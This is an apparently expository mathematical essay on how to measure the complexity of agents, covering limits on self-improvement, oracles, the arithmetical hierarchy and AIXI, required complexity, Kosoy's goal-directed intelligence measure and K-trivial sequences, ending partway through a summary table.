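A program's complexity limits what it can write by itself, and some people have concluded that it also limits how far a program can improve itself. Suppose S is the code of an agent better than every agent of complexity below some number K. A program whose complexity is much lower than K can print S somewhere in a list of all possible strings, but it cannot pick S out. So, the argument goes, no such program can ever produce the better agent.

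The argument works only if K is large, but it often isn't, because a short program can search for a good agent. If a program can compute the scores of candidate agents, a searcher can test every candidate within some limit on length and time and output the best one. That agent's complexity exceeds the searcher's by at most a constant. One forum user guessed that a searcher for highly intelligent agents would need less than a megabyte. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that such an exhaustive searcher always finishes under the conditions given earlier. Another user objected that the test might be long if the agent must also have particular values. The objection is correct because the searcher has to contain the test. The term K(μ) in the bound at the start of this section reflects the same requirement.

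Memory makes the limit matter less, without raising it. A program that simulates a billion neurons needs only a few more bits to simulate a trillion, and will often perform better. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which a civilisation evolves and studies mathematics for trillions of years. By definition, everything this civilisation discovers has a complexity of about 400 bits, far less than that of the person who wrote the program, even though the civilisation is far more capable.

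Observations raise the complexity an agent can reach. A program of N bits that has received O bits of observations can end up in any of about 2^(N+O) states instead of 2^N, and O can be much larger than N. An agent needs observations to learn facts about the world that it can't work out by thought alone, such as how a hidden coin has landed. But the added complexity isn't necessarily useful. Yudkowsky notes that receiving random bits raises complexity too. He also doubts that observations can teach an agent mathematics it couldn't have worked out alone, because a program with unlimited memory can simulate every experience of a given length and its own reaction to each.

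For Legg's criterion, however, the limit is real. Suppose a program q, without outside input, writes a successor p that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Then K(p) ≤ K(q) + c, the usual limit on what a program can write. Legg's theorem gives K(p) > n − c′, so

n < K(q) + c + c′.

This also applies to a chain of successors, since naming the hundredth successor takes only a few more bits than naming the first. An observation could in principle supply the missing number h, but the agent could not check it. If h were too large, the agent would wait forever for programs that never print another symbol, and if h were too small, the agent might leave out the program it needed.

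Yudkowsky discusses the same limit for programs that decide which other programs stop. A solver that is right about all programs up to some size must be at least about that size itself. He points out that a more complex solver does not necessarily handle larger programs, because its size sets only an upper bound on the programs it can handle. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the problem for all machines with up to 50. A self-improving program is therefore likely to run into other obstacles long before it reaches the limit set by its complexity.

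Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires each successor to make further improvements of comparable size with less work than its predecessor needed. The criterion does not involve complexity, so a successor that follows the same policy in a tenth of the time can meet it even though its K(π) is unchanged.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that a fully specified agent that starts as a program and uses only computable resources remains computable however often it revises itself. To become noncomputable, it would need a resource that no program can replace, and the paper notes that finite experiments cannot determine whether a resource meets this condition.

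## Why agents that are not programs have no single complexity

Non-program agents arise in ordinary game theory, even when every opponent is a program. A player who knows the opponent's strategy looks for a best response, a strategy that earns at least as much against it as any other. Against a finite automaton in a repeated game, some finite automaton always plays a best response, although finding it may take a Turing machine. Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that letting the players be Turing machines does not remove this mismatch. In a large class of repeated games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a program can play have no best response that a program can play.

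The endless repetition is essential. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* points out that one Turing machine can easily compute a best response to another when the number of rounds is finite.

### A best response that no program can play

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, construct such strategies for games scored by long-run average. Their method can be adapted to the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Number all programs, and let one player, the examiner, follow this program:

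1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2^t, the opponent's move is an answer to a question about what program t does when its input is its own number. Cooperating means "if it stops, it outputs 0". Defecting means "if it stops, it outputs something else".
2. The examiner cooperates in every round and meanwhile runs the programs in the background, for more steps each time.
3. If a program stops and its output shows that an earlier answer was wrong, the examiner defects forever.

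If program t never stops, both answers are safe. An opponent who gives only safe answers and defects in all the other rounds earns 5 in each of those rounds. The tests become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average, so this opponent averages 5, the highest payoff in the game. A single wrong answer reduces the average to at most 1.

Every deterministic program eventually gives a wrong answer. For any program P that plays against the examiner, there is a program Q that takes a number t, simulates the match up to round 2^t, and outputs 1 if P cooperates in that round and 0 if P defects. Q has its own number, q. In round 2^q, P should defect if Q outputs 1 on input q and cooperate if Q outputs 0. But Q outputs 1 exactly when P cooperates, so P's move is wrong either way. The examiner eventually detects the error, so P averages at most 1 while the best response averages 5. Dargaj and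 Simonsen credit Fortnow and Whang with a similar result, in which the program that plays the examiner's part also runs quickly.

This examiner plays poorly, earning nothing in most rounds against its best opponent. But Dargaj and Simonsen also build versions in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can cooperate in the ordinary rounds, and each punishes the other for departing from the pattern. Rock-paper-scissors allows no such examiner, because for any program, another program can predict each of its moves and play the one that beats it.

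### More policies than whole numbers

Program length assigns a whole number to every agent that is a program, and only finitely many of these agents share each number. No measure can do this for all policies.

**Theorem.** In an endless game with two moves, no measure gives every policy a whole number while giving each number to only finitely many policies.

Suppose a measure assigned every deterministic policy a whole number, with only finitely many policies at each number. We could then list all the deterministic policies as π₁, π₂, π₃, …, starting with those at 0, then those at 1, and so on. Now take the agent that in round n, whatever the history, makes the opposite move to π_n. Its policy is deterministic but differs from each π_n in round n, so it is missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption.

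The proof also works if each number can be assigned to an infinite list of policies, because we can merge the lists into one. So some number must be assigned to more policies than any list can hold. In the state count from game theory, that value is infinity, which is assigned to all the remaining strategies.

Using real numbers avoids the theorem but does not give a measure of complexity. Suppose each agent plays a fixed sequence of ups and downs, and we read the sequence as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Almost every agent then gets a unique number, but the number no longer measures program length. An agent's first move determines which half of the scale it falls in, and infinitely many agents lie below any point above 0.

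The theorem would matter little if nobody could ever describe the agents left out. Dobrev (2025), in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition*, observes that infinite functions are as numerous as the real numbers, but only countably many of them, no more than an infinite list can hold, have descriptions. Counting alone does not rule out a measure that covers AIXI, the best response to the examiner and every other agent that appears in somebody's theorem, and such a measure would be enough for any practical purpose.

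### Complexity relative to an oracle

One way to cover more agents is to let programs consult an oracle. An oracle A is an infinite list of yes-or-no answers, one for each whole number. The reference machine gets one additional instruction, which takes a number n and returns the nth answer. The complexity of π relative to A is then

K^A(π) = the length in bits of the shortest program that computes π and may consult A.

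The halting oracle's nth answer gives whether the program in the nth program-input pair ever stops on its input. The earlier example of a non-program agent reads out these answers, so it now has a program of a few dozen characters. The best response to the examiner also has a short program, which uses the oracle to check whether program t stops on its own number and, if it does, runs it to get its output.

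For a fixed oracle A, the invariance theorem still holds. If two reference machines both have access to A, a translator can pass each question on to A, so the two measures differ by at most a constant. The same is true for two different oracles if a program with access to either one can compute the other's answers, because the translator can then compute the answers it needs. In all other cases, no constant bounds the difference between the two measures.

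Suppose the answers of oracles A and B come from two separate infinite sequences of coin tosses. With probability 1, neither oracle computes the other. There are only countably many programs that consult A, so together they compute at most countably many answer sequences. The tosses for B match each of these sequences with probability 0, so the probability that they match any of them is also 0. The same argument works with A and B exchanged.

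Let agent α play up in round n if A's nth answer is yes and down if it is no, and let agent β do the same with B.

| Agent | Relative to A | Relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| α | a few dozen characters | no program |
| β | no program | a few dozen characters |

Someone who measures with A finds α very simple and β infinitely complex, while someone who measures with B finds the opposite, and neither is mistaken.

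The disagreement extends to program agents. Let α* copy the first million moves of α and then play up forever, and let β* do the same with β. Both are program agents, and each almost certainly has a K of about a million bits. With access to A, α* needs only a fixed piece of code and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits. But β* still needs about a million bits, because access to A does not increase the number of short programs. With access to B, the order is reversed. If the agents copy a billion moves instead, the gap grows to about a billion bits, so no constant bounds the disagreement.

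Conflicts also arise between oracles more orderly than lists of coin tosses. In the mid-1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed two sets of whole numbers, neither of which computes the other, although a program can list the members of each in some order. The halting oracle computes both sets. Two agents that read out these sets reverse their order when one set replaces the other as the oracle, as α and β do.

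We can also compare agents without making an arbitrary choice of oracle. One agent is at most as hard as another if a program that can look up the second agent's moves can compute the first agent's. Agents that can compute each other in this way share a Turing degree. Hodes (1998), in *Turing reducibility and Turing degrees*, describes these degrees as the units of computational complexity for this comparison. However, the comparison leaves α and β unranked. It also puts every program agent in the lowest degree, so an agent with a table of a million coin tosses ties with one that always plays up.

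### Every oracle has a stronger one

A single oracle C can combine A and B by giving A's answers at the even numbers and B's at the odd ones. Both α and β then have short programs that use C. One can interleave an infinite list of oracles in a similar way, which suggests looking for an oracle that computes all the others, as a universal machine can simulate all other machines.

No such oracle exists. For any oracle A, let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the programs that can consult it. Let A′ be the oracle whose nth answer is yes if p_n stops on input n, and no otherwise.

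A′ computes A. To find A's nth answer, we write a program that ignores its input, looks up that answer, and stops if it is yes or runs forever if it is no. We then find the program's number in the list and look up A′'s answer for that number.

A does not compute A′. Suppose some program that consults A did. We could use it to write a program r that takes a number n, works out A′'s nth answer, and then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Since r may consult A, it is on the list as p_k for some k. On input k, r stops exactly if p_k does not stop on k, which is a contradiction because r is p_k.

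A′ is therefore strictly stronger than A, and another oracle is stronger than A′. The same is true of C and any other combination of oracles.

The counting theorem leads to the same conclusion. Every policy has a short program that consults an oracle listing the policy's moves. If K^A never exceeded any other oracle's measure by more than a constant, K^A would therefore be finite for every policy. But only countably many programs consult A, and there are uncountably many policies, so K^A is infinite for some of them.

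### Short definitions instead of short programs

AIXI has no program but has a two-page definition, so perhaps an agent's complexity should be the length of its shortest definition. A definition has to be in some language, and a natural candidate is the formal language of arithmetic. It has symbols for addition, multiplication and equality, the usual logical words, and phrases such as "for every whole number". It can define both AIXI and the agent that reads out the halting oracle, so both have a shortest definition of finite length.

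An agent's definition can be much shorter than its shortest program, even when the agent is a program. In a game of a million rounds, consider the alphabetically first list of a million moves whose player has a K above 900,000 bits. Such a list exists because there are far more lists than programs of up to 900,000 bits. Its player has no short program, but it has a short definition because the description of its list can be translated into arithmetic. That definition would be little help to someone who wanted to build the player.

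The language of arithmetic also leaves out some agents. Suppose all its definitions that pick out a policy for an endless game with two moves are listed by length, and alphabetically within each length. Let δ be the agent that in round n makes the opposite move to the nth policy on the list. δ differs from every policy on the list, so the language cannot define it. We can define δ in English without contradiction because our definition uses the notion "definition in the language of arithmetic that picks out a policy", which the language of arithmetic cannot express. A richer language can express this notion, but the same construction then gives an agent that the richer language cannot define, so there is always a stronger language, just as there is always a stronger oracle.

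Allowing definitions in any language does not help either. For each agent, someone can design a language in which "a" is its name, so every agent has a definition one character long. Suppose instead we allow only definitions that an ordinary reader of English would understand. Call an agent that plays a finite list of moves a list player, put the list players in order, and consider "the first list player that no definition of 200 characters or fewer picks out". Only finitely many definitions are that short, so such a player must exist. But the quoted phrase picks that player out in fewer than 100 characters, which is a contradiction.

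Logicians call this Berry's paradox. The usual resolution is that "definable in English" is not precise, so "shortest definition in English" is not a measure. The corresponding phrase for programs, "the shortest program on U", produces no paradox because it is well defined, even though no algorithm can always find that program.

### Levels of uncomputability, and where AIXI stands

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions into levels instead of measuring length. A question's level depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check.

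| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a k such that … | The program stops: there is a step at which it has stopped. |
| Π₂ | For every j there is a k such that … | The program stops on every input. |
| Σ₃ | There is an i such that for every j there is a k such that … | The program stops on every input from some point on. |

Forms that start with "there is" belong to a Σ level, and forms that start with "for every" belong to a Π level. A question is in Δ_n if it has both a Σ_n form and a Π_n form. Δ₁ contains the questions that a program can decide. Δ₂ contains the limit computable questions, for which a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be clear that the guesses have settled.

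With finitely many actions, a policy that has a Σ_n or a Π_n form is in Δ_n. "The agent takes action a" means the same as "the agent takes none of the other actions", so each form can be turned into the other.

The levels correspond to a particular series of oracles. A program with the halting oracle H can decide exactly the questions in Δ₂, and one with H′, the stronger oracle built from H by the construction above, can decide exactly those in Δ₃. The hierarchy is therefore a standard scale that does not depend on the reference machine.

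Leike and Hutter placed several versions of AIXI on this scale. The table shows the levels they proved sufficient in an endless game with discounting. An agent is near-optimal if its expected reward is within a fixed ε of the maximum after every history.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
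| AIXI, counting only rewards in histories that never end | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Each exactly optimal agent is one level above its near-optimal version because of ties. To choose between two actions, the agent estimates their values more and more closely. If the values differ, it eventually finds out which is larger, but if they are equal, it can refine its estimates forever without confirming the tie. An agent that only has to be within ε of the best can stop once its estimates are accurate enough.

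The two versions of AIXI differ because the mathematical theory includes environments that may end without warning. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another earns 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. Hutter's original definition for endless games ignores rewards in histories that end, so it prefers 0.01. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a definition that counts all rewards. Their version takes the 1 and is also one level lower. (With a fixed last round, the original definition is at Δ₃, or Δ₂ if near-optimal. Here the policy has to work for any number of rounds supplied as an input.)

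They argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be of any use in research, because an ordinary program cannot approach anything of higher complexity. The near-optimal version that counts all rewards meets this condition, and still does if ε shrinks towards zero over time at a computable rate, so little optimality is sacrificed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same condition to agents that seek information instead of reward. For finite horizons, two of these agents are in Δ₃ and have near-optimal versions in Δ₂.

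The levels in the table are upper limits, and the evidence for a lower limit on AIXI's level is weaker. Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof covers the original definition in endless games, and only for specially constructed reference machines. For an arbitrary reference machine, they prove only that AIXI is not in Δ₁. AIXI's exact level may therefore depend on the reference machine, even though the scale does not.

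The scale is also very coarse. All program agents are in Δ₁, however long their programs are. The agent that reads out the halting oracle, near-optimal AIXI and the two agents that read out Friedberg and Muchnik's sets are all in Δ₂, although neither of the last two can compute the other. Most policies, including α and β with probability 1, are not on the scale, because there are only as many formulas as whole numbers and there are more policies than that.

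### Agreeing on an oracle

One practical reply is that nobody needs to rank every policy. To compare near-optimal AIXI with the best response to the examiner, one can use the halting oracle. Both agents then have finite programs, and the difference in length is as meaningful as it is for ordinary programs, up to the usual constant. The halting oracle is the weakest standard oracle that covers both agents, so the choice isn't arbitrary.

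The reply is sound, and researchers already fix an oracle when a problem requires one. AIXI's hypotheses do not include a world that contains another AIXI, so two such agents cannot predict each other properly. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, address this with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues invented earlier. Given a program and a probability, this oracle determines whether the program outputs 1 with more than that probability, and the program may itself call the oracle. If the program outputs 1 with exactly the given probability, the oracle may answer at random. This prevents a program from making the oracle wrong by querying it about itself and then doing the opposite. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents can predict one another consistently when they have such an oracle.

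For measuring length, however, even "a reflective oracle" is not specific enough. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Either answer would be correct. A programmer can write infinitely many such programs by adding useless instructions, and the answer for each can be chosen freely. One reflective oracle can therefore encode all the moves of α, and another all the moves of β. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to let agents predict one another, but a ranking by K^A would have to specify which oracle it uses.

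The oracle that makes AIXI measurable can also reverse the order of two agents that are programs and don't need an oracle. One is the player whose list was the first with a K above 900,000 bits. The other follows 500,000 coin tosses and then plays up from then on. By ordinary program length, the coin-toss player is almost certainly simpler by about 400,000 bits. With the halting oracle, its program is still about 500,000 bits long, but the first player's program is perhaps a few thousand. That program goes through all programs of up to 900,000 bits, uses the oracle to find which of them stop after every history of the million-round game, runs those, crosses off the lists they play, and takes the first list that is left.

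To avoid this, one could rank agents first by their level in the arithmetical hierarchy and then, within each level, by program length with that level's standard oracle. Program agents would keep their usual order, and AIXI would rank above them. But because level would always take priority over length, an agent with a table of a trillion coin tosses would count as simpler than the agent that reads out the halting oracle, even though that agent can be described in one sentence. Weighing levels against bits would require deciding how many bits a level is worth, and the theory of computation provides no such number.

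## Comparing non-program agents through programs that do as well

A non-program agent has no shortest program, but some program may still earn as much as the agent does. In a game that pays 1 for each up and nothing for a down, with later rewards discounted, the agent that reads out the halting oracle plays down whenever a program on its list runs forever. A program that always plays up therefore earns more. For this agent, K(π) is infinite, but k(V(π)) is only a few characters. Required complexity can thus place some non-program agents in the same ordering as program agents without an oracle.

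### A finite table matches any agent below the optimum

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the reward of round i is multiplied by γ^i for a fixed γ below 1, and that there are finitely many actions and observations, where each observation includes the reward. Let V* be the highest score that agents can reach or approach.

**Theorem.** If V(π) is below V*, some finite table performs at least as well as π.

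1. Let δ = V* − V(π). Choose a deterministic agent σ that scores more than V* − δ/2. There is one, because tossing coins between fixed rules never earns more on average than the best of those rules.
2. The rounds after round m add at most γ^(m+1) + γ^(m+2) + … = γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ) to any score. Choose m large enough to bring this below δ/2.
3. Let τ copy σ for m rounds and then play up forever. The two agents expect the same rewards up to round m, and after that τ loses at most δ/2. So τ scores more than V* − δ, which is V(π).

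A finite table can hold the first m rounds of τ, so k(V(π)) is finite. The proof shows only that a good enough table exists, so it works even if no program can compute the environment. It also covers Legg and Hutter's Υ, which has no γ. Total reward under Υ cannot exceed 1, so σ's expected reward after round m shrinks to zero as m grows, and we can choose m based on σ. Therefore, for every agent that scores less than AIXI on Υ, some program scores at least as much as that agent.

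Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and makes its first move before it observes anything. The table needs one entry for the first move, two for the second (one for each observation), and 512 for the tenth. Ten steps take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries of one bit each, so k(V(π)) is at most 1,023 bits plus the length of the code that reads the table. The table can leave out the agent's own past moves because earlier entries determine them. A table covering every combination of past moves and observations would have 349,525 entries.

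The bound quickly becomes useless as an estimate. With γ = 0.95 and an agent whose performance is below the optimum by 1 per cent of the maximum, m has to be 104, and the table has about 2 × 10^31 entries. If a short program computes the environment, a program that works out good moves is far shorter than the table. Leike and Hutter cut off the future at the same point to prove that an agent that knows its computable environment can come arbitrarily close to the optimum and still be a program.

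### Where no table is enough

The theorem does not cover agents that reach V* itself. For example, a game could reward "up" in round n if the nth program on the list stops, and "down" if it runs forever. An agent that follows the halting oracle's answers gets every reward. Every program makes at least one mistake, so none reaches V* and k(V*) is infinite.

As x approaches V* from below, k(x) stays finite but grows without limit. There are only finitely many programs of up to B bits, so the best of them misses V* by some fixed amount, and any score closer than that requires more than B bits. The growth can be very slow, though. To get the first million rounds right, a program needs only the number one million and the number of computations in those rounds that stop. It runs all of them until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The two numbers take about 80 bits.

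No program can compute the rewards in that game, but the same thing happens in the discounted prisoner's dilemma, where Nachbar and Zame found program opponents against which no program earns the best payoff. By the theorem, programs can still get arbitrarily close to the best payoff, so k is infinite only for the best payoff itself.

If performance means success in the long run, programs may not even come close to matching an agent that is not a program. A long-run average ignores any finite number of rounds, so the later rounds can't be neglected, and storing a table of the first m moves doesn't help. Against the examiner of the previous section, the best response averages 5 and no deterministic program averages more than 1. Without coin flips, k(x) is therefore infinite for every x above 1. Dargaj and Simonsen report an even stronger result by Fortnow and Whang, who found an opponent against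 which no program is eventually near-optimal, however loosely one defines "near".

Another example is a predictor with the halting oracle, which can learn every computable sequence in Legg's sense, meaning that it makes only finitely many mistakes on each. It goes through all programs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each would print the symbols seen so far and at least one more, and follows the first that would. Any program that comes before the right one either prints a wrong symbol or eventually stops printing, after which the predictor skips it. No program can do as well, since for each one there is a computable sequence on which its every guess is wrong. Legg defines the complexity of a set of sequences as the length of the shortest program that learns them all. This is required complexity under this standard, and it is infinite for the set of all computable sequences.

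Even with discounting, a stricter definition of "near-optimal" can rule out every program. V(π) measures an agent from the first round, so τ can score well although it plays blindly after round m. Leike and Hutter require near-optimality after every history, including those longer than m rounds. They construct reference machines for which no program meets this requirement when AIXI's weights are used to define what is best. After certain histories, one action gives a reward of ½ forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a particular computation stops, and otherwise the environment ends. An agent that chose well after all such histories would solve the halting problem.

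### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Required complexity depends on the game, so somebody has to choose one. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, g, instead looks for the goal and the beliefs under which an agent is hardest to match. In the notation used here,

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and ζ, of k_{U,ζ}(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

- U is the goal, a discounted sum of rewards, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes it.
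- ζ is the prior, a weighted mixture of the environments the agent might be in. The agent's performance is the value of U it can expect under ζ.
- k_{U,ζ}(π) is the length of the shortest program that performs at least as well as π by that standard.
- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which weights environments by program length as Υ does. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the average, under the weights of ζ₀, of the logarithm of an environment's weight in ζ₀ divided by its weight in ζ. It is zero if the two priors agree.

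Subtracting K(U) prevents contrived goals from giving an agent a high score. Any deterministic agent is optimal for the goal "do exactly what this agent does". But a program for that goal has to contain the agent's policy, so K(U) is about as large as K(π) and the difference is about zero.

A reader of Kosoy's proposal objected that this construction adds only a small wrapper to the policy. Any way of compressing the goal would also compress the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy agreed about the contrived goal, but her measure uses whichever goal gives the largest difference. For some agents, a different goal is far simpler than any policy that serves it equally well.

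It isn't obvious how such agents can exist when running time doesn't count. If a program can compute both U and ζ, then "do what is best for U under ζ" is itself a short program, apart from the problem of ties. Kosoy first concluded that g only made sense with her five-part cost, which counts time and memory. She later noticed that program length is enough, because no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, even though a program can compute each environment in it. By the argument about B above, getting ever closer to the optimum under that prior takes ever longer programs, so g has no upper limit among program agents.

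However, no program agent has an infinite g. A program agent does as well as itself, so k_{U,ζ}(π) is at most K(π), and so is g. If g is infinite for a given goal and prior, no program does as well as the agent, so by the table theorem the agent must be exactly optimal.

AIXI with ζ₀ as its prior qualifies because no program is optimal under that prior. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal reference machine, although Kosoy remarks that it becomes computable for some reference machines.

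### A weakness in the term for the prior

Another reader asked whether D would almost always be infinite, since it is infinite whenever ζ gives no weight to something that ζ₀ allows. Kosoy replied that D compares weights over whole environments, and is the smallest value over all ways of writing the two priors as mixtures of the same environments. D is still infinite for a prior that is certain of a single environment, which she welcomes because it excludes dogmatic agents.

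She also meant this term to stop anyone from hiding a policy in the prior. As she defines it, it doesn't. Take an agent that plays a list of a million coin tosses and then plays up forever, and construct a prior for it:

1. Put 7/8 of the weight on an environment that pays 1 in every round until the agent departs from the list, and nothing afterwards. Spread the other 1/8 as ζ₀ does.
2. Every environment keeps at least an eighth of its weight in ζ₀, so D is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
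3. Let the goal be to collect these rewards with γ = 0.999999. Its program is short. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scores at least 7/8.
4. A player who departs from the list in the first million rounds gives up at least 0.999999^1,000,000, or 37 per cent, of what the special environment pays. It scores at most 1/8 + 7/8 × 0.63, or about 0.68.

Any program that does as well must therefore contain the list, so g is nearly a million for an agent that only recites coin tosses. One could prevent this by subtracting K(ζ), the length of the shortest program that generates the prior, instead of D. K(ζ) is about a million bits for the special prior, so g would then be about zero.

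The same change would also limit how much g depends on the reference machine. It would make g a combination of three program lengths, each of which shifts by at most the translation constant, so g would shift by at most three times that constant. Kosoy states that her version also shifts by a constant, but she gives no proof, and D is an average whose weights depend on the machine. However, a D that is finite on one machine is finite on every machine, so the choice of machine doesn't affect which agents have an infinite g for some goal and prior.

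Much of the rest of her proposal is conjecture. She thinks one can prove that intelligence is rare, meaning that a program that picks an agent by tossing coins is unlikely to pick one with a high g. This is false if D is the prior term, because an agent that plays an endless series of coin tosses gets an unlimited g when the construction above is applied to longer and longer parts of the series. Using K(ζ) instead removes that counterexample, but the claim is still open.

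She also conjectures that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a well-defined goal and prior, in the sense that if two pairs of goal and prior both explained its intelligence, the best policy for one pair would also be nearly optimal for the other. A reader pointed out that this would not let an observer deduce the goal, because two goals can share a best policy. Kosoy answered that she wants to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't require identifying it. She added that her formal statement of the conjecture is probably false, though another version might hold.

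### A program close to an uncomputable best agent

Hutter treated AIXI as the definition of artificial intelligence, but Dobrev objects that nobody can program it. He instead defines AI as any computable policy that is sufficiently close to the best one.

Dobrev's best policy differs from AIXI because he does not discount rewards. He grades each possible life of the agent with an infinite list of numbers. The first number is the long-run average of good observations minus bad ones, and the rest are the rewards of the individual rounds, in order. The first number on which two lives differ decides which is better, so speed matters only when long-run success is equal. Dobrev added the later numbers because the long-run average does not depend on when success arrives. A chess program he wrote with his students had a similar fault. It looked three moves ahead and valued all wins equally, so it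 stayed three moves away from victory instead of winning.

The best policy chooses the action with the highest expected grade. Dobrev defines this expectation by giving equal weight to all worlds that a Turing machine with k states can generate and that agree with the history so far, then letting k grow without limit.

Two policies are close if their expected grades are close. To compare two grades, we take the differences between their corresponding numbers, giving each difference half the weight of the one before. The grades are close if the running total of these weighted differences always stays between −ε and ε. The first total is the difference in long-run success. With ε = 0.05, a policy that averages 0.8 is therefore not close to a best policy that averages 0.9, regardless of its early rewards.

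The table theorem therefore doesn't show that any program passes. Dobrev asserts in his abstract that some computable policies come close to the best one, but he admits in the paper that he cannot prove this for the algorithm he proposes. The algorithm looks for the simplest machine that reproduces the history within a time limit, uses it to look h rounds ahead, and picks the most promising action. He argues informally that it approaches the best policy as h grows. If success were measured by discounted reward instead of the long-run average, the theorem would guarantee a program within any ε of the best. But the examiner shows that programs can fall far short of the best long-run average in a single game, so Dobrev's claim needs a proof.

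Closeness also does not rank the agents that pass. One could rank tolerances by the length of the shortest program whose value is within ε of the best policy's, but this would be required complexity again, with k(V* − ε) in place of k(V(π)).

### The complexity of the first n decisions

One can also ignore performance and measure the complexity of an agent's policy π over the first n rounds. A finite table can list the agent's moves in those rounds for every series of observations, even if no program computes the whole policy. Let K_n(π) be the length of the shortest program that prints this table. Every deterministic policy then has a value for every n, and changing the reference machine changes K_n(π) by at most a constant that is the same for all n.

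The curves separate many agents for which K(π) is infinite. Among agents that ignore their observations, with n around a million, the moves of an endless coin tosser take about a million bits. The moves of the agent that reads out the halting oracle take about 80 bits plus a constant, by the counting trick described above. Always-up takes at most about 40 bits, nearly all of them for specifying n.

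With discounting, the curve also gives an upper bound on the required complexity. A program that copies the agent's first m moves and then plays up loses at most the value of the later rounds. For γ = 0.95 and m = 100, this is 0.6 per cent of the maximum score, so a program of complexity K_100(π) plus a constant can come that close to the agent's score.

But a curve is not a number, and curves can cross. Let two agents take turns tossing coins. The first tosses in rounds 1 to 10, the second in rounds 11 to 100, the first again in rounds 101 to 1,000, and so on, with each playing up while the other tosses. Nearly all of their complexity comes from the tosses:

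| Rounds so far | Tosses by the first agent | Tosses by the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 910 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 910 | 9,090 |
| 100,000 | 90,910 | 9,090 |
| 1,000,000 | 90,910 | 909,090 |

The two agents alternate in the lead forever, and each lead is larger than the last. Taking n large enough usually settles a ranking that depends on a constant, but it cannot settle this one. *Universal computably enumerable sets and initial segment prefix-free complexity* (2011) describes the standard way to compare such curves. One sequence ranks no higher than another if its curve never exceeds the other's by more than a fixed constant. Under this rule, the two agents are incomparable.

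### Uncomputable agents with the simplest possible curve

Whether the curve shows that an agent is a program depends on which kind of programs the reference machine uses. The standard machine uses prefix-free programs, none of which is the beginning of another. With these, printing the first n moves takes at least about K(n) bits, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n, because counting the moves gives n. A program agent that ignores its observations needs no more than K(n) plus a constant. Sequences with this lowest possible curve are called K-trivial, and some of them are uncomputable, so an agent that is not a program can also have this curve.

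Bienvenu and Shen (2014), in *K-trivial, K-low and MLR-low sequences*, credit the discovery to Robert Solovay in the 1970s and give a proof. It relies on the fact that short prefix-free programs are scarce. If each program of length L costs 2^(−L), all of them together cost at most 1. In terms of an agent, the construction goes like this:

1. Start with an agent that always plays down. For each n, give its first n moves a program about as long as the shortest known program for n. All of these together cost at most 1.
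2. Changing the move in round u to up spoils the programs for every n from u onwards. Replacing them costs about 2^(−K(u)) + 2^(−K(u+1)) + …, and this sum shrinks towards zero as u grows.
3. List all the sets of whole numbers that some program can enumerate as W₁, W₂, W₃, …. For each W_j, wait for a member u that is greater than 2j and whose replacement cost is below 2^(−j). If one turns up, play up in round u, and then ignore W_j.

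The replacements add less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the total stays below 2. Making every program one bit longer halves the total to below 1, and the curve remains within a constant of K(n).

Yet no program computes the agent. Because u has to exceed 2j, at most half of the rounds up to any point are changed to up, so the agent plays down infinitely often. If a program computed the policy, another program could list the rounds in which the agent plays down. That list would be one of the sets W_j, and since it is infinite, it would have a suitable member that step 3 changed to up. The list of down rounds would then include a round in which the agent plays up, which is a contradiction.

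K-trivial sequences are weak in other respects too. Bienvenu and Shen show that the halting oracle computes every K-trivial sequence, a result of Chaitin's, and that no K-trivial sequence computes the halting oracle. Perhaps their most striking property, according to *Solovay functions and their applications in algorithmic randomness* (2016), is that a K-trivial sequence used as an oracle shortens no finite string's program by more than a constant. No other sequences have this property. A K-trivial oracle therefore changes the complexity of every agent with a finite list by at most a constant, whereas the coin-toss oracles of the previous section could reverse the order of two such agents.

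The puzzle disappears if we use plain programs, whose end is marked by something outside the program. Bienvenu and Shen note that if the first n moves of a sequence never take more than log₂ n bits plus a constant, the sequence is computable. So the convention about where programs end determines whether we can use the curve to tell a program agent from a non-program agent, even though it hardly matters for the complexity of a single agent.

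The table sets these substitutes beside those of the previous section.

| Substitute | Agents it covers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Required complexity, k(V(π)) | With discounting, every agent below the optimum | Everything about an agent except its score. Infinite at some optima and for many kinds of long-run success |
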